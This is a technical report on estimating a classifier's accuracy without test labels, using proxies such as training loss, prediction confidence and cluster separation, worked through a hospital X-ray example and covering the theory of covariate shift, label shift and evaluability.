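# Estimating a classifier's accuracy without test labels: training loss, prediction confidence and cluster separation

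## What is being estimated, and from what information?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one class from a fixed list. Its accuracy is the share of inputs for which it predicts the true class. Developers usually measure accuracy by comparing the classifier's predictions with labels that people have given to test examples by hand. Often the data of interest have no labels, because labelling takes money or an expert's time, so researchers have looked for proxies, which are numbers that can be computed without test labels and may predict accuracy on unseen data. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, named the problem of estimating accuracy without test labels automatic model evaluation; others call it unsupervised accuracy estimation. Proxies can be based on the classifier's loss on its training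 data, the confidence of its predictions, or how cleanly the data separate into clusters.

*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar et al., 2021) gives the example of a practitioner who wants to use an X-ray classifier at a new hospital. Suppose the classifier sorts chest X-rays into three classes (normal, pneumonia, other disease), and the hospital has 5,000 images that no radiologist has labelled. The task is to estimate how many of the 5,000 the classifier gets right.

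### From an image to an accuracy

A neural network turns an image into numbers, layer by layer. The numbers at an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, form the image's feature vector. The output layer then produces one raw score $z_j$ for each class $j$, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}$$

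Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The predicted class is the one with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is the classifier's confidence. Stacking the probabilities for the whole folder gives the prediction matrix, a table of 5,000 rows and three columns that can be computed without labels.

Accuracy does. If $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted class of image $i$, $y_i$ the true class and $M$ the number of images, then

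$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Error is one minus accuracy.

Cross-entropy also requires labels. For one example, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the true class. With the probabilities above, it is 0.41 if the true class is the first, 1.41 if it is the second and 2.41 if it is the third. The training loss is the average cross-entropy over the labelled training examples. Two classifiers can both be correct on an example but have different losses. If one gives the true class 0.34 and the other two classes 0.33 each, its loss is 1.08, while one that gives the true class 0.99 has a loss of 0.01.

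Classifiers tend to be more accurate on the examples they learned from than on others. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus accuracy on unseen data. A classifier is calibrated if, of the predictions it makes with confidence $p$, a share $p$ are correct. For example, a calibrated classifier correctly classifies 67% of the X-rays to which it assigns confidence 0.67. Its average confidence therefore equals its accuracy.

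The hospital's machines and patients may not resemble those behind the training images. Source data are data from the training distribution, target data are the unlabelled images in the folder, and any difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. Under such a shift, accuracy measured on source data can be far from accuracy on target data. Guillory and colleagues used source accuracy to estimate how well twelve networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, would classify sketches, artistic renditions, video frames and newly collected photographs of the same classes. The estimates were off by 23 percentage points on average.

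### Which labels are missing

"Without test labels" means without labels on the target data. The classifier was still trained on labelled examples, and some proxies use additional labelled source data. The table includes only what is needed to compute each proxy once the network is trained.

| Proxy | Labelled training data | Labelled source validation set | Unlabelled target inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
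| Training loss | yes | no | no |
| Average confidence | no | no | yes |
| Thresholded confidence | no | yes | yes |
| Cluster-separation score | no | no | yes |

A validation set consists of labelled source examples that the developers kept out of training. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) uses one to set a threshold on confidence. If the X-ray classifier gets 1,800 of 2,000 validation images right, the method picks the threshold that its confidence exceeds on exactly 1,800 of them, perhaps 0.62. The method then counts how many images in the hospital's folder have confidence above that threshold. If 3,900 of the 5,000 do, the estimated accuracy is 78%.

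A cluster-separation score compares the spread within groups of feature vectors with the distance between groups. An algorithm can form the groups without labels if someone specifies how many to look for. Bontonou, Béthune and Gripon (2020), in *Predicting the Accuracy of a Few-Shot Classifier*, computed such a score, the Davies-Bouldin index, on unlabelled images, but the network that produced the feature vectors had been trained on labelled photographs of other classes.

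Training loss, in the first row of the table, contains no information about the folder, so its value is the same for every hospital that uses the classifier. Guillory and colleagues raise this objection to all measures based only on the model and its training data, because under distribution shift these measures still give the same accuracy for every test set. Training loss makes more sense in few-shot tasks, which are classification tasks with only a few labelled examples per class. Each task has its own small training set and its own classifier, so the loss varies from task to task. Bontonou and colleagues mostly worked with five classes and five labelled examples of each. They used all 25 examples for training, which left none for a validation set.

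Even proxies that use the target inputs depend on an assumption about the shift, because no method works for every kind of shift, as Garg and colleagues proved. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) describes the common assumption that the mix of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its label does not. For example, the hospital may see more elderly patients, but a given X-ray must be as likely to mean pneumonia there as anywhere else.

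### Three goals that the literature mixes

The hospital might want an accuracy estimate, such as 78%, for the classifier it has. Or it might be choosing among three classifiers and want to know which is best on its folder, in which case only their ranking matters. The manufacturer might have folders from a dozen hospitals and want to know where its one classifier does worst. A proxy can be good at one of these problems and poor at another.

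In *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) call the last two model-centric and dataset-centric evaluation. They describe the dataset-centric problem as estimating a fixed model's accuracy on several datasets. But they score proxies by correlation with accuracy, so a proxy can score well by rising and falling with accuracy even if its values don't match it. Few-shot researchers study a variant in which the feature extractor stays fixed and the tasks change.

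Choosing a model can take much less information than estimating its accuracy. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) points out that an example on which all candidates predict the same class cannot change how they rank by accuracy. If two X-ray classifiers disagree on only 50 of the 5,000 images, you need at most 50 labels to tell which is more accurate on the folder. Those labels give almost no indication of whether the more accurate one is right 60% or 95% of the time.

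An invented example shows how much ranking hospitals by a classifier's accuracy can differ from estimating the accuracy itself. One classifier is used at five hospitals. The table gives its true accuracy at each hospital, two proxies, and a constant guess of 70%, all in per cent.

| | True accuracy | Proxy A | Proxy B | Constant guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 90 | 96 | 99 | 70 |
| Hospital 2 | 80 | 93 | 98 | 70 |
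| Hospital 3 | 70 | 90 | 96 | 70 |
| Hospital 4 | 60 | 87 | 90 | 70 |
| Hospital 5 | 50 | 84 | 60 | 70 |
| Pearson correlation | | 1.00 | 0.83 | undefined |
| Spearman correlation | | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error (points) | | 20.0 | 18.6 | 12.0 |

Both proxies rank the hospitals correctly, but as estimates of accuracy they are off by almost 20 percentage points. The constant guess is closer to the true accuracies, although it cannot rank the hospitals.

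The bottom rows use the three measures that recur in this field. Pearson correlation shows how nearly the proxy values $x_i$ and the accuracies $a_i$ lie on a straight line:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(a_i-\bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar{a})^2}}$$

Pearson correlation, $r$, runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Some studies instead report $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy explained by a fitted straight line. With a single proxy, this is the square of $r$. Spearman correlation is Pearson correlation computed on ranks, so it depends only on order. For a proxy that falls as accuracy rises, as training loss should, the ideal value of either correlation is −1. Mean absolute error, $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\hat{a}_i - a_i|$, is the average absolute difference between estimated accuracy $\hat{a}_i$ and true accuracy $a_i$ over $N$ datasets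 or models.

Mean absolute error measures how well a method estimates accuracy itself, while Spearman correlation measures how well it ranks models or datasets. A Pearson correlation near 1 means that a straight line could convert the proxy into an accuracy. For proxy A, that line is accuracy = (A − 69) / 0.3, but finding it requires labels to measure the true accuracy at two or more hospitals.

A line that fits one collection of datasets may also fail on another. Deng and Zheng made thousands of altered copies of labelled image sets by swapping backgrounds, rotating objects and changing colours. They then measured the distance between each copy's feature vectors and those of the training set. Distance and accuracy had a Spearman correlation of about −0.91. But the straight line they fitted to these copies predicted 79.8% accuracy on Caltech, a collection of real photographs on which the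 classifier scored 93.4%. Caltech's plain backgrounds made its images unlike the training images and also easy to classify. Caltech was the easiest of the three real photograph sets they tried, but the line predicted that it would be the hardest.

Bontonou and colleagues draw the same distinction, noting that correlations do not measure the ability to predict performance. So they also read average confidence directly as an accuracy. Over 10,000 few-shot tasks it was off by 2.40 points on average, against 4.14 points for guessing the mean accuracy every time. The accuracies simply did not vary very much, so even the constant guess was fairly close. (That guess also takes labels, since someone has to know the mean.)

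### The alternative: label a few examples

A proxy has a harder competitor than a constant guess. The hospital could draw some images at random from its folder, pay a radiologist to label them, and count. If the accuracy on $n$ labelled images is $\hat{a}$, the standard error of that figure is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n}}$$

and the usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side. At 80% accuracy and 400 labels the standard error is 2 points, so the interval is about plus or minus 4 points. With 100 labels it is plus or minus 8, and getting down to 2 takes 1,600.

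The half-width of a 95% interval can't be compared directly with a proxy's mean absolute error, because it is larger than a typical miss. For errors that follow a bell curve, the average miss is about 0.8 standard errors. At 80% accuracy, that is 1.6 points with 400 labels, 3.2 with 100 and 5 with 40. A proxy that misses by 5 points on average is therefore about as accurate as an estimate from 40 random labels, which a radiologist might get through in an afternoon. The 2.40-point error of Bontonou and colleagues looks better by this standard, since matching it at 80% accuracy would take roughly 175 random labels from a large pool, seven times as many as each of their tasks had in total.

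Measured errors agree with the formula. In *Fault-Tolerant Evaluation for Sample-Efficient Model Performance Estimators* (2026), using four times as many labels roughly halved the error. Random samples from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, gave a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 9.8 points with 20 labels and 5.0 points with 80.

A labelled sample is a strong rival because it relies on so few assumptions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) states that on the order of $\ln(1/\delta)/\alpha^2$ fresh labels are enough to estimate the true score to within $\alpha$, with a chance $\delta$ of failure, for any model and any distribution. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the severity of the shift. However, the labelled examples must be drawn independently and at random from the target data, so ten X-rays of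 one patient provide less information than one X-ray from each of ten patients.

The simple interval becomes unreliable for small samples. If a classifier gets 20 out of 20 right, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as though its accuracy were certainly 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many evaluations with known accuracies and found that, with 100 examples, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which behaves roughly as if the sample held two extra right answers and two extra wrong ones. For 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, also found the simple interval among the least accurate for small samples and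 high scores. With 400 labels and 80% accuracy, the Wilson interval is 75.8% to 83.6%, nearly the same as the simple one.

The hospital could also combine labelled and unlabelled data. Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data*, used 20 to 100 labelled examples, 1,000 unlabelled ones and the output probabilities of several classifiers. They fitted a statistical model of how those probabilities vary with the true class, and used it to infer the missing labels. Their performance estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates made from the labelled examples alone. The method works with any number of classifiers, though extra ones help. It assumes that the labelled and unlabelled examples come from the same distribution, so the hospital would have to label images from its own folder.

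## Can accuracy be known at all without test labels?

Suppose the hospital has no labels for its own images. It does have enough labelled source images to know exactly how source inputs and labels go together, and enough unlabelled images of its own to know exactly how often each kind of image occurs. Garg and colleagues proved that even this isn't enough to work out a classifier's accuracy on the hospital's images, unless the hospital also assumes something about how the source and hospital distributions differ.

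### The identifiability result

Let $p_s(x,y)$ be the source distribution of inputs and labels, $p_t(x)$ the distribution of target inputs, and $p_t(y\mid x)$ the probability of each label given a target input. The hospital knows the first two, but it could observe the third directly only with labels for its own images. A quantity is identifiable if the available information allows only one value for it. The proposition is that, for an arbitrary classifier, target accuracy is identifiable if and only if $p_s(x,y)$, $p_t(x)$ and the assumptions about the shift allow only one $p_t(y\mid x)$.

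One half of the proof is a calculation. If only one $p_t(y\mid x)$ is possible, the error follows from it:

$$\text{error} = \sum_x p_t(x)\,\bigl(1 - p_t(\hat{y}(x)\mid x)\bigr),$$

where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the classifier's prediction for $x$. For the other half, suppose there are two classes, 0 and 1, and two candidates for $p_t(y\mid x)$, called $p$ and $p'$, which both fit everything the hospital knows but disagree on some inputs. Take a classifier that predicts 0 wherever $p$ gives class 1 a higher probability than $p'$ does, and predicts 1 wherever $p$ gives it a lower one. On every input where the candidates disagree, this classifier is wrong more often if $p$ is true than if $p'$ is true, so its overall error is higher under $p$. The hospital's information is the same in both cases, and no method can return the right error in both.

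That classifier was chosen for the proof because its accuracy differs between the two candidates. For some other classifier, extra mistakes on one group of patients might exactly offset fewer mistakes on another, so both candidates would give the same accuracy. But a general method cannot rely on such cancellation.

Garg and colleagues conclude that finding a classifier's accuracy is in general as hard as finding the best possible classifier for the target data. Moreo (2025) proved a related equivalence for two classes in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*. A perfect method for predicting accuracy, calibrating a classifier on unlabelled target data, or estimating the share of each class there would also solve the other two problems. For example, class shares can be calculated from accuracy by splitting the target images by predicted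 class. Accuracy is the share of positives among images predicted positive, and one minus the share of positives among the rest.

The earlier point that no method works for every kind of shift follows from this, at least for methods that have to work for any classifier. A method turns the available information into a single accuracy estimate. If two kinds of shift both fit that information but give different accuracies, the estimate is wrong for at least one of them.

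### Covariate shift and label shift

Researchers mostly assume one of two kinds of shift. Covariate shift is the name for the assumption described earlier, that only the mix of inputs changes:

$$p_t(x) \neq p_s(x), \qquad p_t(y\mid x) = p_s(y\mid x).$$

Under label shift, the mix of classes changes but the inputs within each class look the same as before:

$$p_t(y) \neq p_s(y), \qquad p_t(x\mid y) = p_s(x\mid y).$$

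*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) describes a clinic that trains a pneumonia classifier in August, when 0.1% of the patients in its data have the disease. In January the classifier predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. Label shift is a reasonable description, because pneumonia causes what doctors see on the X-ray, and an outbreak changes how many people are ill without changing what the illness looks like. Covariate shift may be a poor description, because it assumes that the probability of pneumonia given the input stays the same. If the only input were whether the patient has a cough, that probability could rise substantially for patients with a cough during an epidemic.

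Covariate shift is a more natural assumption when the input causes the label, as when a doctor predicts lung disease from a patient's smoking history. In practice it is often unclear which assumption fits, and the accuracy estimate can depend heavily on the choice.

### The same unlabelled data, two accuracies

In an invented example, every X-ray is of type A or type B, and every patient is either healthy (class 0) or has pneumonia (class 1). The classes are balanced in the source data, where 90% of class 0 images and 30% of class 1 images are type A. The classifier predicts 0 for A and 1 for B, so it is wrong on 10% of class 0 and 30% of class 1, and its source error is 20%. Type A makes up 60% of the source images and 78% of the images at the new hospital.

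Under label shift, the new share $q$ of class 0 must satisfy $0.9q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.78$, so $q = 0.8$. The error is then $0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.3$, or 14%.

Under covariate shift, the class proportions within each image type are the same as in the source data, where 25% of type A images belong to class 1 and 12.5% of type B images belong to class 0. The error is $0.78 \times 0.25 + 0.22 \times 0.125$, or 22.25%.

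The unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but the classifier is more accurate at the new hospital than on the source data in one case and less accurate in the other.

With real data, researchers usually do this calculation by weighting the classifier's mistakes on labelled source examples by $p_t(x)/p_s(x)$ under covariate shift and by $p_t(y)/p_s(y)$ under label shift.

| Mistake | Share of source data | Weight, covariate shift | Contribution to error | Weight, label shift | Contribution to error |
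|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A, class 1 | 15% | 1.30 | 19.5% | 0.40 | 6% |
| Type B, class 0 | 5% | 0.55 | 2.75% | 1.60 | 8% |
| Total | 20% | | 22.25% | | 14% |

The label-shift weights depend on $q$, which the hospital cannot observe. Lipton and colleagues find $q$ by solving the equation above, or a system of equations when there are more classes. The coefficients are the rates at which the classifier predicts each class for each true class, measured on labelled source data. The method requires that every class in the target data also occurs in the source data, and that the equations have a unique solution. There would be no unique solution if type A were equally common in both classes, because the share of type A would then be the same for any $q$.

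Without any assumption, a 78% share of type A images is compatible with any error rate from 0% (all patients with type A images are healthy and all those with type B are ill) to 100% (the reverse). Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out label shift. For example, no mix of the two classes could produce 95% type A images, since even among healthy patients only 90% have them. But covariate shift is compatible with any share, so we can't tell from a share between 30% and 90% which assumption holds.

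Garg and colleagues make the same point with two classes whose inputs follow two bell curves, and state that the two errors differ for every classifier. That claim is too strong, and it results from a sign error in the last step of their derivation. In the A/B example, a classifier that always predicts 0 has an error of 38.75% under covariate shift and 20% under label shift, while one that always predicts 1 has errors of 61.25% and 80%. With continuous inputs, moving a classifier's cut-off takes it gradually from one extreme to the other, so the two errors are equal at some cut-off. The corollary still holds, since one classifier with two different errors is enough to prove it.

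More unlabelled images would not help either. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves a parallel result for prediction sets, which list several plausible classes for an input instead of one. The proof constructs two target distributions that share source data and target inputs but need different thresholds to include the true class often enough. Even unlimited unlabelled inputs are not enough to distinguish them, and a rule that is safe for both produces needlessly large sets on one. Target labels solve the problem, but the number required grows in proportion to $K \log K / \varepsilon^2$, where $K$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerance on the thresholds.

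### When the usual assumptions are not enough

Even when the covariate shift assumption is correct, it determines accuracy only if every kind of target input also occurs in the source data. If a new hospital's scanner produces a type of image that the source data lacks, there are no source examples of that type to reweight. According to *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025), no method can efficiently estimate a target average from finite samples under covariate shift alone. Either the input distributions or the quantity being averaged, which here is whether the classifier is wrong, must also satisfy some regularity condition.

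Similar limits apply to learning a new classifier. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) presents impossibility theorems showing that a classifier learned from labelled source data and unlabelled target data can be wrong more than half the time, even when covariate shift holds and source and target inputs are close by a standard measure.

Some shifts fit neither description. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) covers a case in which the label and some features change together, while the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those features, stays the same. The target distribution is identifiable there too, but the proof also requires a form of linear independence between classes in the source data. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* deals with changes in the population that coincide with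 faults in the data. For example, a hospital might get older patients and a badly adjusted scanner in the same month. Choosing among these methods requires knowing roughly where the change came from.

### Labels that the classifier has already seen

Kunal Talwar's *Toward a theory of Evaluability*, from November 2026, considers a problem separate from distribution shift, in which the developer may have trained on the evaluator's labelled examples. This is hard to rule out when a model has learned from much of the internet. Anyone who judges a classifier by its training loss has the same problem.

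Talwar frames the problem as a game. Nature picks a distribution of inputs and a labelling rule from a known class of rules. A learner and an evaluator both receive the same $n$ labelled examples. The learner uses them, and any other information, to produce a classifier. The evaluator sees the classifier's outputs on those $n$ examples and must estimate its error on the whole distribution. The estimate has to be good whatever classifier the learner produces. The setting is realisable, meaning the true labels follow some rule in the class.

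Two classifiers can both memorise the sample even if one labels all other inputs correctly and the other labels them all incorrectly. Their outputs on the sample are identical, so the evaluator has to give them the same estimate. But their true errors differ by the probability that a new input is not in the sample, so the estimate must be off by at least half that probability for one of them.

Evaluation from these outputs therefore works only if a sample of reasonable size covers nearly all the inputs that will occur. Talwar calls such a distribution amenable, meaning that for each number $t$ there is a set of at most $t$ inputs such that the probability $a_t$ of an input outside the set shrinks towards zero as $t$ grows. If an evaluator can estimate the error to within $e(k)$ on average from $k$ examples, then some set of at most $k$ inputs must account for all but $2e(k)$ of the probability.

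A classifier's performance on its training examples is a better guide to its accuracy when the same inputs recur, as words do. In a collection of Reddit posts with 4.2 billion word occurrences and 3.46 million distinct words, 1,000 words account for nearly three quarters of the occurrences and 100,000 for nearly 99%. No two X-rays are the same, however, so a classifier could have memorised 10,000 of them and still give any answer for the next one.

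For amenable distributions, Talwar also gives a method that works. The evaluator uses one part of the sample to read off the classifier's predictions and another part to see how often each input occurs with each label, and counts any input without a known prediction as an error. Memorisation does no harm here, because the memorised inputs are the ones that will come up again. If a transit agency's chatbot has memorised the price of a monthly pass, it will still give the right answer to the many passengers who ask. Suppose $k$ inputs have all but $\gamma$ of the probability and there are $K$ classes. Then

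$$n = \frac{k \ln (k/\delta)}{\alpha} + \frac{2\,(k \ln K + \ln (2/\delta))}{\alpha^2}$$

examples are enough to estimate the error to within $3\alpha + \gamma$, except with probability $2\delta$. With 1,000 possible inputs and two classes, that comes to about 8.6 million examples for an estimate within 4 points with 95% probability. A few hundred fresh labels would do about as well. The formula's constants may be loose, but Talwar proves that for some scores no evaluator can avoid the growth with $k$.

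### What fresh unlabelled inputs add

Talwar then gives the evaluator fresh unlabelled inputs and lets it query the classifier on inputs outside the sample. If the labelled examples are enough to determine the true labelling rule, the evaluator can in principle work out the correct label for a fresh input and compare it with the classifier's output. If they are not enough, unlabelled inputs cannot supply the missing information. Suppose several rules in the class fit the labelled sample and the learner picks one of them at random. The classifier has no errors if that rule is the true one and some errors otherwise, but the evaluator's queries return the same answers in both cases.

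The number of labels needed to identify a rule depends on the VC dimension of its class, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. For example, rules on a line that assign label 1 to everything above a cut-off have VC dimension 1, because a cut-off can give a single point either label, but no cut-off gives the left of two points label 1 and the right one label 0. Talwar's lower bound is that the evaluator generally needs at least about as many labelled points as the VC dimension, however many unlabelled points it has. A parity rule, for instance, checks whether a chosen subset of $d$ bits contains an odd number of ones, and identifying the subset takes on the order of $d$ labels. There are exceptions to the bound when the distribution and the class fit together in a special way.

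With that many labels, the evaluator might as well train a new classifier. Talwar replies that training can be expensive or computationally hard, and that an organisation may want to use the same model for many tasks.

Even with enough labels, the evaluator cannot just check that the classifier gets the sample right and nearly follows some rule in the class. A classifier that memorised the sample could pass both checks while following a wrong rule everywhere else. Talwar addresses this with self-correctors, which come from research on testing computer programs. For parity rules and uniformly random inputs, a self-corrector finds the value at $x$ by picking a random string of bits $r$ and querying the classifier at $r$ and at the string obtained by flipping the bits of $x$ wherever $r$ has a one. For a true parity rule, the two outputs differ exactly when the value at $x$ is 1. Repeating this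 with many random strings and taking the majority answer recovers the rule that the classifier mostly follows, even if some queries hit memorised examples.

The evaluator can then compare the recovered rule with the labelled examples, and use fresh unlabelled inputs to measure how often the classifier disagrees with it. For parity rules, this takes roughly $d/\alpha^2$ labelled examples and as many unlabelled ones, ignoring logarithmic factors. With high probability, the estimate is at least the true error and at most a constant multiple of the true error plus $\alpha$. Talwar's other examples are also simple rules on strings of bits, which are very different from X-rays.

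### What each proxy assumes in place of labels

In the A/B example, training loss, average confidence and cluster separation each have the same value under label shift as under covariate shift, because all three are computed only from source data and unlabelled target inputs. You have to add an assumption to estimate accuracy from any of them.

Estimating accuracy from training loss assumes that the generalisation gap is small, or at least similar for all the classifiers being compared. Talwar's two memorising classifiers violate this assumption as badly as possible, since both are perfect on the training data but one is wrong everywhere else.

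Average confidence is a sound estimate of accuracy if the classifier is calibrated on the target data. Say the A/B classifier outputs the source probabilities, so that its confidence is 0.75 on type A and 0.875 on type B. Its average confidence at the new hospital is then 77.75%, which is exactly its accuracy under covariate shift. Under label shift the accuracy is 86%, because the classifier is now right on 92% of type A images and 64% of type B. (Thresholded confidence depends instead on a threshold from source data still being the right one for the target.)

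Cluster separation indicates accuracy only if the clusters correspond to the true classes and the classifier's predictions match the clusters. At the new hospital, types A and B are completely separate groups, but under covariate shift a quarter of the patients in group A have pneumonia. Talwar suggests that a good feature map might turn images into a suitable distribution over clusters, such as one with a cluster for each breed of dog. Even then, a few labelled images could represent the rest of their cluster only if the classifier tends to get the whole cluster right or the whole cluster wrong.

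## What does training loss say about accuracy on unseen data?

A classifier's loss on new examples equals its training loss plus a gap:

$$L_{\text{test}} = L_{\text{train}} + G$$

This is true by definition, since $G$ is just the difference between the two losses. Training loss is a useful proxy only if we know something about $G$. Suppose three X-ray classifiers have training losses of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30. If the gap is 0.20 for all of them, their test losses are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50, in the same order. If the gaps are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.10, the test losses are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, and the classifier with the lowest training loss is the worst of the three. Across any set of classifiers or tasks,

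$$\text{Cov}(L_{\text{train}}, L_{\text{test}}) = \text{Var}(L_{\text{train}}) + \text{Cov}(L_{\text{train}}, G),$$

so the two losses rise together if the gap is constant, rises with training loss, or falls only slowly as training loss rises. The reversed order is a real possibility, because a larger network or a longer training run often lowers the training loss and widens the gap. (The new examples here come from the source distribution.)

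Test loss also gives a lower bound on accuracy. A misclassified example has a true-class probability of at most one half, so it adds at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ to the total loss. The error rate is therefore at most the mean test loss divided by 0.69. A mean test loss of 0.20 guarantees an accuracy of at least 71%, but a high loss does not imply a low accuracy, because a classifier can be right with low confidence.

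### When theory supplies the gap

For simple models, classical statistics has formulas for the gap. The statistician Bradley Efron's version, for squared error, compares the training error with the error on fresh labels for the same inputs. If $y_i$ are the training labels and $\hat{y}_i$ the fitted predictions, the expected difference is

$$\frac{2}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \text{Cov}(\hat{y}_i, y_i).$$

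Statisticians call this the optimism of the training error. The covariance is large when a prediction follows the noise in its own label. In a linear regression with $d$ coefficients and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the optimism is $2d\sigma^2/n$. With 100 examples, 10 coefficients and a noise variance of 1, the expected training error is 0.9 and the expected error on fresh labels is 1.1. Generalised cross-validation gives nearly the same answer and does not require the noise variance. It divides the training error by $(1 - d/n)^2$, which here gives 0.9/0.81, or about 1.11.

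Akaike's information criterion, the counterpart for cross-entropy, adds $d/n$ to the mean training loss. It assumes that training has found the best-fitting parameters, that the model can come close to the true probabilities, and that there are many more examples than parameters. The last assumption fails for large networks. One network discussed below has 154,464 weights and 50,000 training examples, so the correction would be 3.09, which is more than the entire loss of a classifier that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 (2.30). Generalised cross-validation also breaks down when a linear model has as many coefficients as examples, because the training error is then zero and the formula becomes 0/0.

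*Decoupled Descent* (Lovig, 2026) uses a simple regression problem to show why the ratio of examples to parameters matters. The inputs are random, every true label is zero, and the model takes one step of gradient descent, which changes the parameters in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Suppose the training and test errors both start at 1. In a large problem with as many examples as parameters and a step size of 0.25, Lovig's formulas give a training error of 0.31 and a test error of 0.63 after the step. With 100 times as many examples as parameters and a step size 100 times smaller, the errors are 0.559 and 0.563.

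### Near-zero loss with chance accuracy

In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that large networks can fit training images with randomly assigned labels. Because these labels are unrelated to the images, the network's accuracy on new images is at chance, or 10% with ten classes, even though its training loss is close to zero. The experiments showed that ordinary training can produce a memorising classifier like those Talwar constructed in theory, described in the previous section.

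Networks trained on true labels usually do much better than chance on unseen data. But their training loss can also fall to near zero, so a low loss doesn't distinguish them from a network that has memorised noise.

The loss also depends on the scale of the network's outputs. With two classes, let the margin $m$ be the true class's score minus the other class's score. The loss on that example is $\ln(1+e^{-m})$. Doubling all the scores changes no predictions, but it lowers the loss from 0.127 to 0.018 on a correctly classified example with a margin of 2, and raises it from 2.127 to 4.018 on a misclassified example with a margin of −2.

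Suppose a classifier is right on all its training examples and on 90% of new ones, with a margin of 2 when it is right and −2 when it is wrong. Doubling its scores cuts the training loss by a factor of seven and raises the test loss from 0.33 to 0.42, but leaves its accuracy on new examples at 90%.

Something similar happens in real training runs. *Experimental Analysis of Neural Network-Based Image Classification on the CIFAR-10 Dataset* (2026) tracked the training of a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Training loss fell from 1.81 to 0.16. Loss on validation images was lowest around the fourth to sixth epoch (pass through the training data), then rose to 1.13 while accuracy levelled off.

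The training method can also affect the scale of a network's outputs. *Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) suggests that the outputs can keep growing after the network has fitted all its training examples, and that Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, amplifies this growth more than gradient descent with momentum does. If so, two networks could have different training losses only because their developers used different optimisers.

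### Equal training loss, different test error

Liao, Miranda and colleagues (2018), in *A Surprising Linear Relationship Predicts Test Performance in Deep Networks*, tried to remove the effect of scale. They first made networks with the same architecture and nearly the same training loss but different test errors. One way was to pretrain a five-layer network for 30 epochs on CIFAR-10 images with some labels randomly swapped, then train it for 80 epochs on the correct labels. From each run they picked the saved network whose training loss was closest to 0.006. All these networks classified every training image correctly, but those pretrained with more swapped labels did worse on test images. Starting from larger random weights, without pretraining, had the same effect.

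Their correction relies on a property of networks with ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive input unchanged. If you multiply one layer's weights by a positive number, the network's outputs are multiplied by the same number (provided that there are no separate bias terms in later layers). So

$$f(W_1,\dots,W_K;x) = \rho_1 \cdots \rho_K \, f(\tilde{W}_1,\dots,\tilde{W}_K;x),$$

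where $\rho_k$ is the norm, or overall size, of layer $k$'s weights and $\tilde{W}_k$ is the same layer rescaled to norm 1. Layerwise normalisation drops the factors $\rho_k$. It leaves every prediction unchanged but gives a new cross-entropy.

Liao and colleagues saw no apparent relation between training and test loss before normalisation, but afterwards the points lay almost exactly on a line. The main fit, for three-layer networks with different amounts of corrupted pretraining, had a slope of 0.836, an intercept of 0.377 and an $R^2$ of 0.9998. The table gives this fit and two others for the same architecture on CIFAR-10, and includes one column that was calculated for this report.

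| Networks in the fit | Slope | Intercept | $R^2$ | $(1-\text{slope}) \times \ln 10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different amounts of corrupted pretraining | 0.836 | 0.377 | 0.9998 | 0.378 |
| No pretraining | 0.812 | 0.433 | 0.966 | 0.434 |
| No pretraining, plus networks trained on random labels | 0.964 | 0.084 | 0.9999 | 0.082 |

The final column suggests that the small intercept in the last row follows merely from the slope and the size of the losses. Liao and colleagues note in an appendix that all the normalised losses are close to $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, the loss of a classifier that gives ten classes equal probability. If both losses are always near 2.30, any line fitted to them must pass close to the point (2.30, 2.30), so its intercept is about $(1-\text{slope}) \times 2.30$. Liao and colleagues instead interpreted the small intercept as a sign that training loss is very close to test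 loss, and hence that these networks do generalise in the classical sense.

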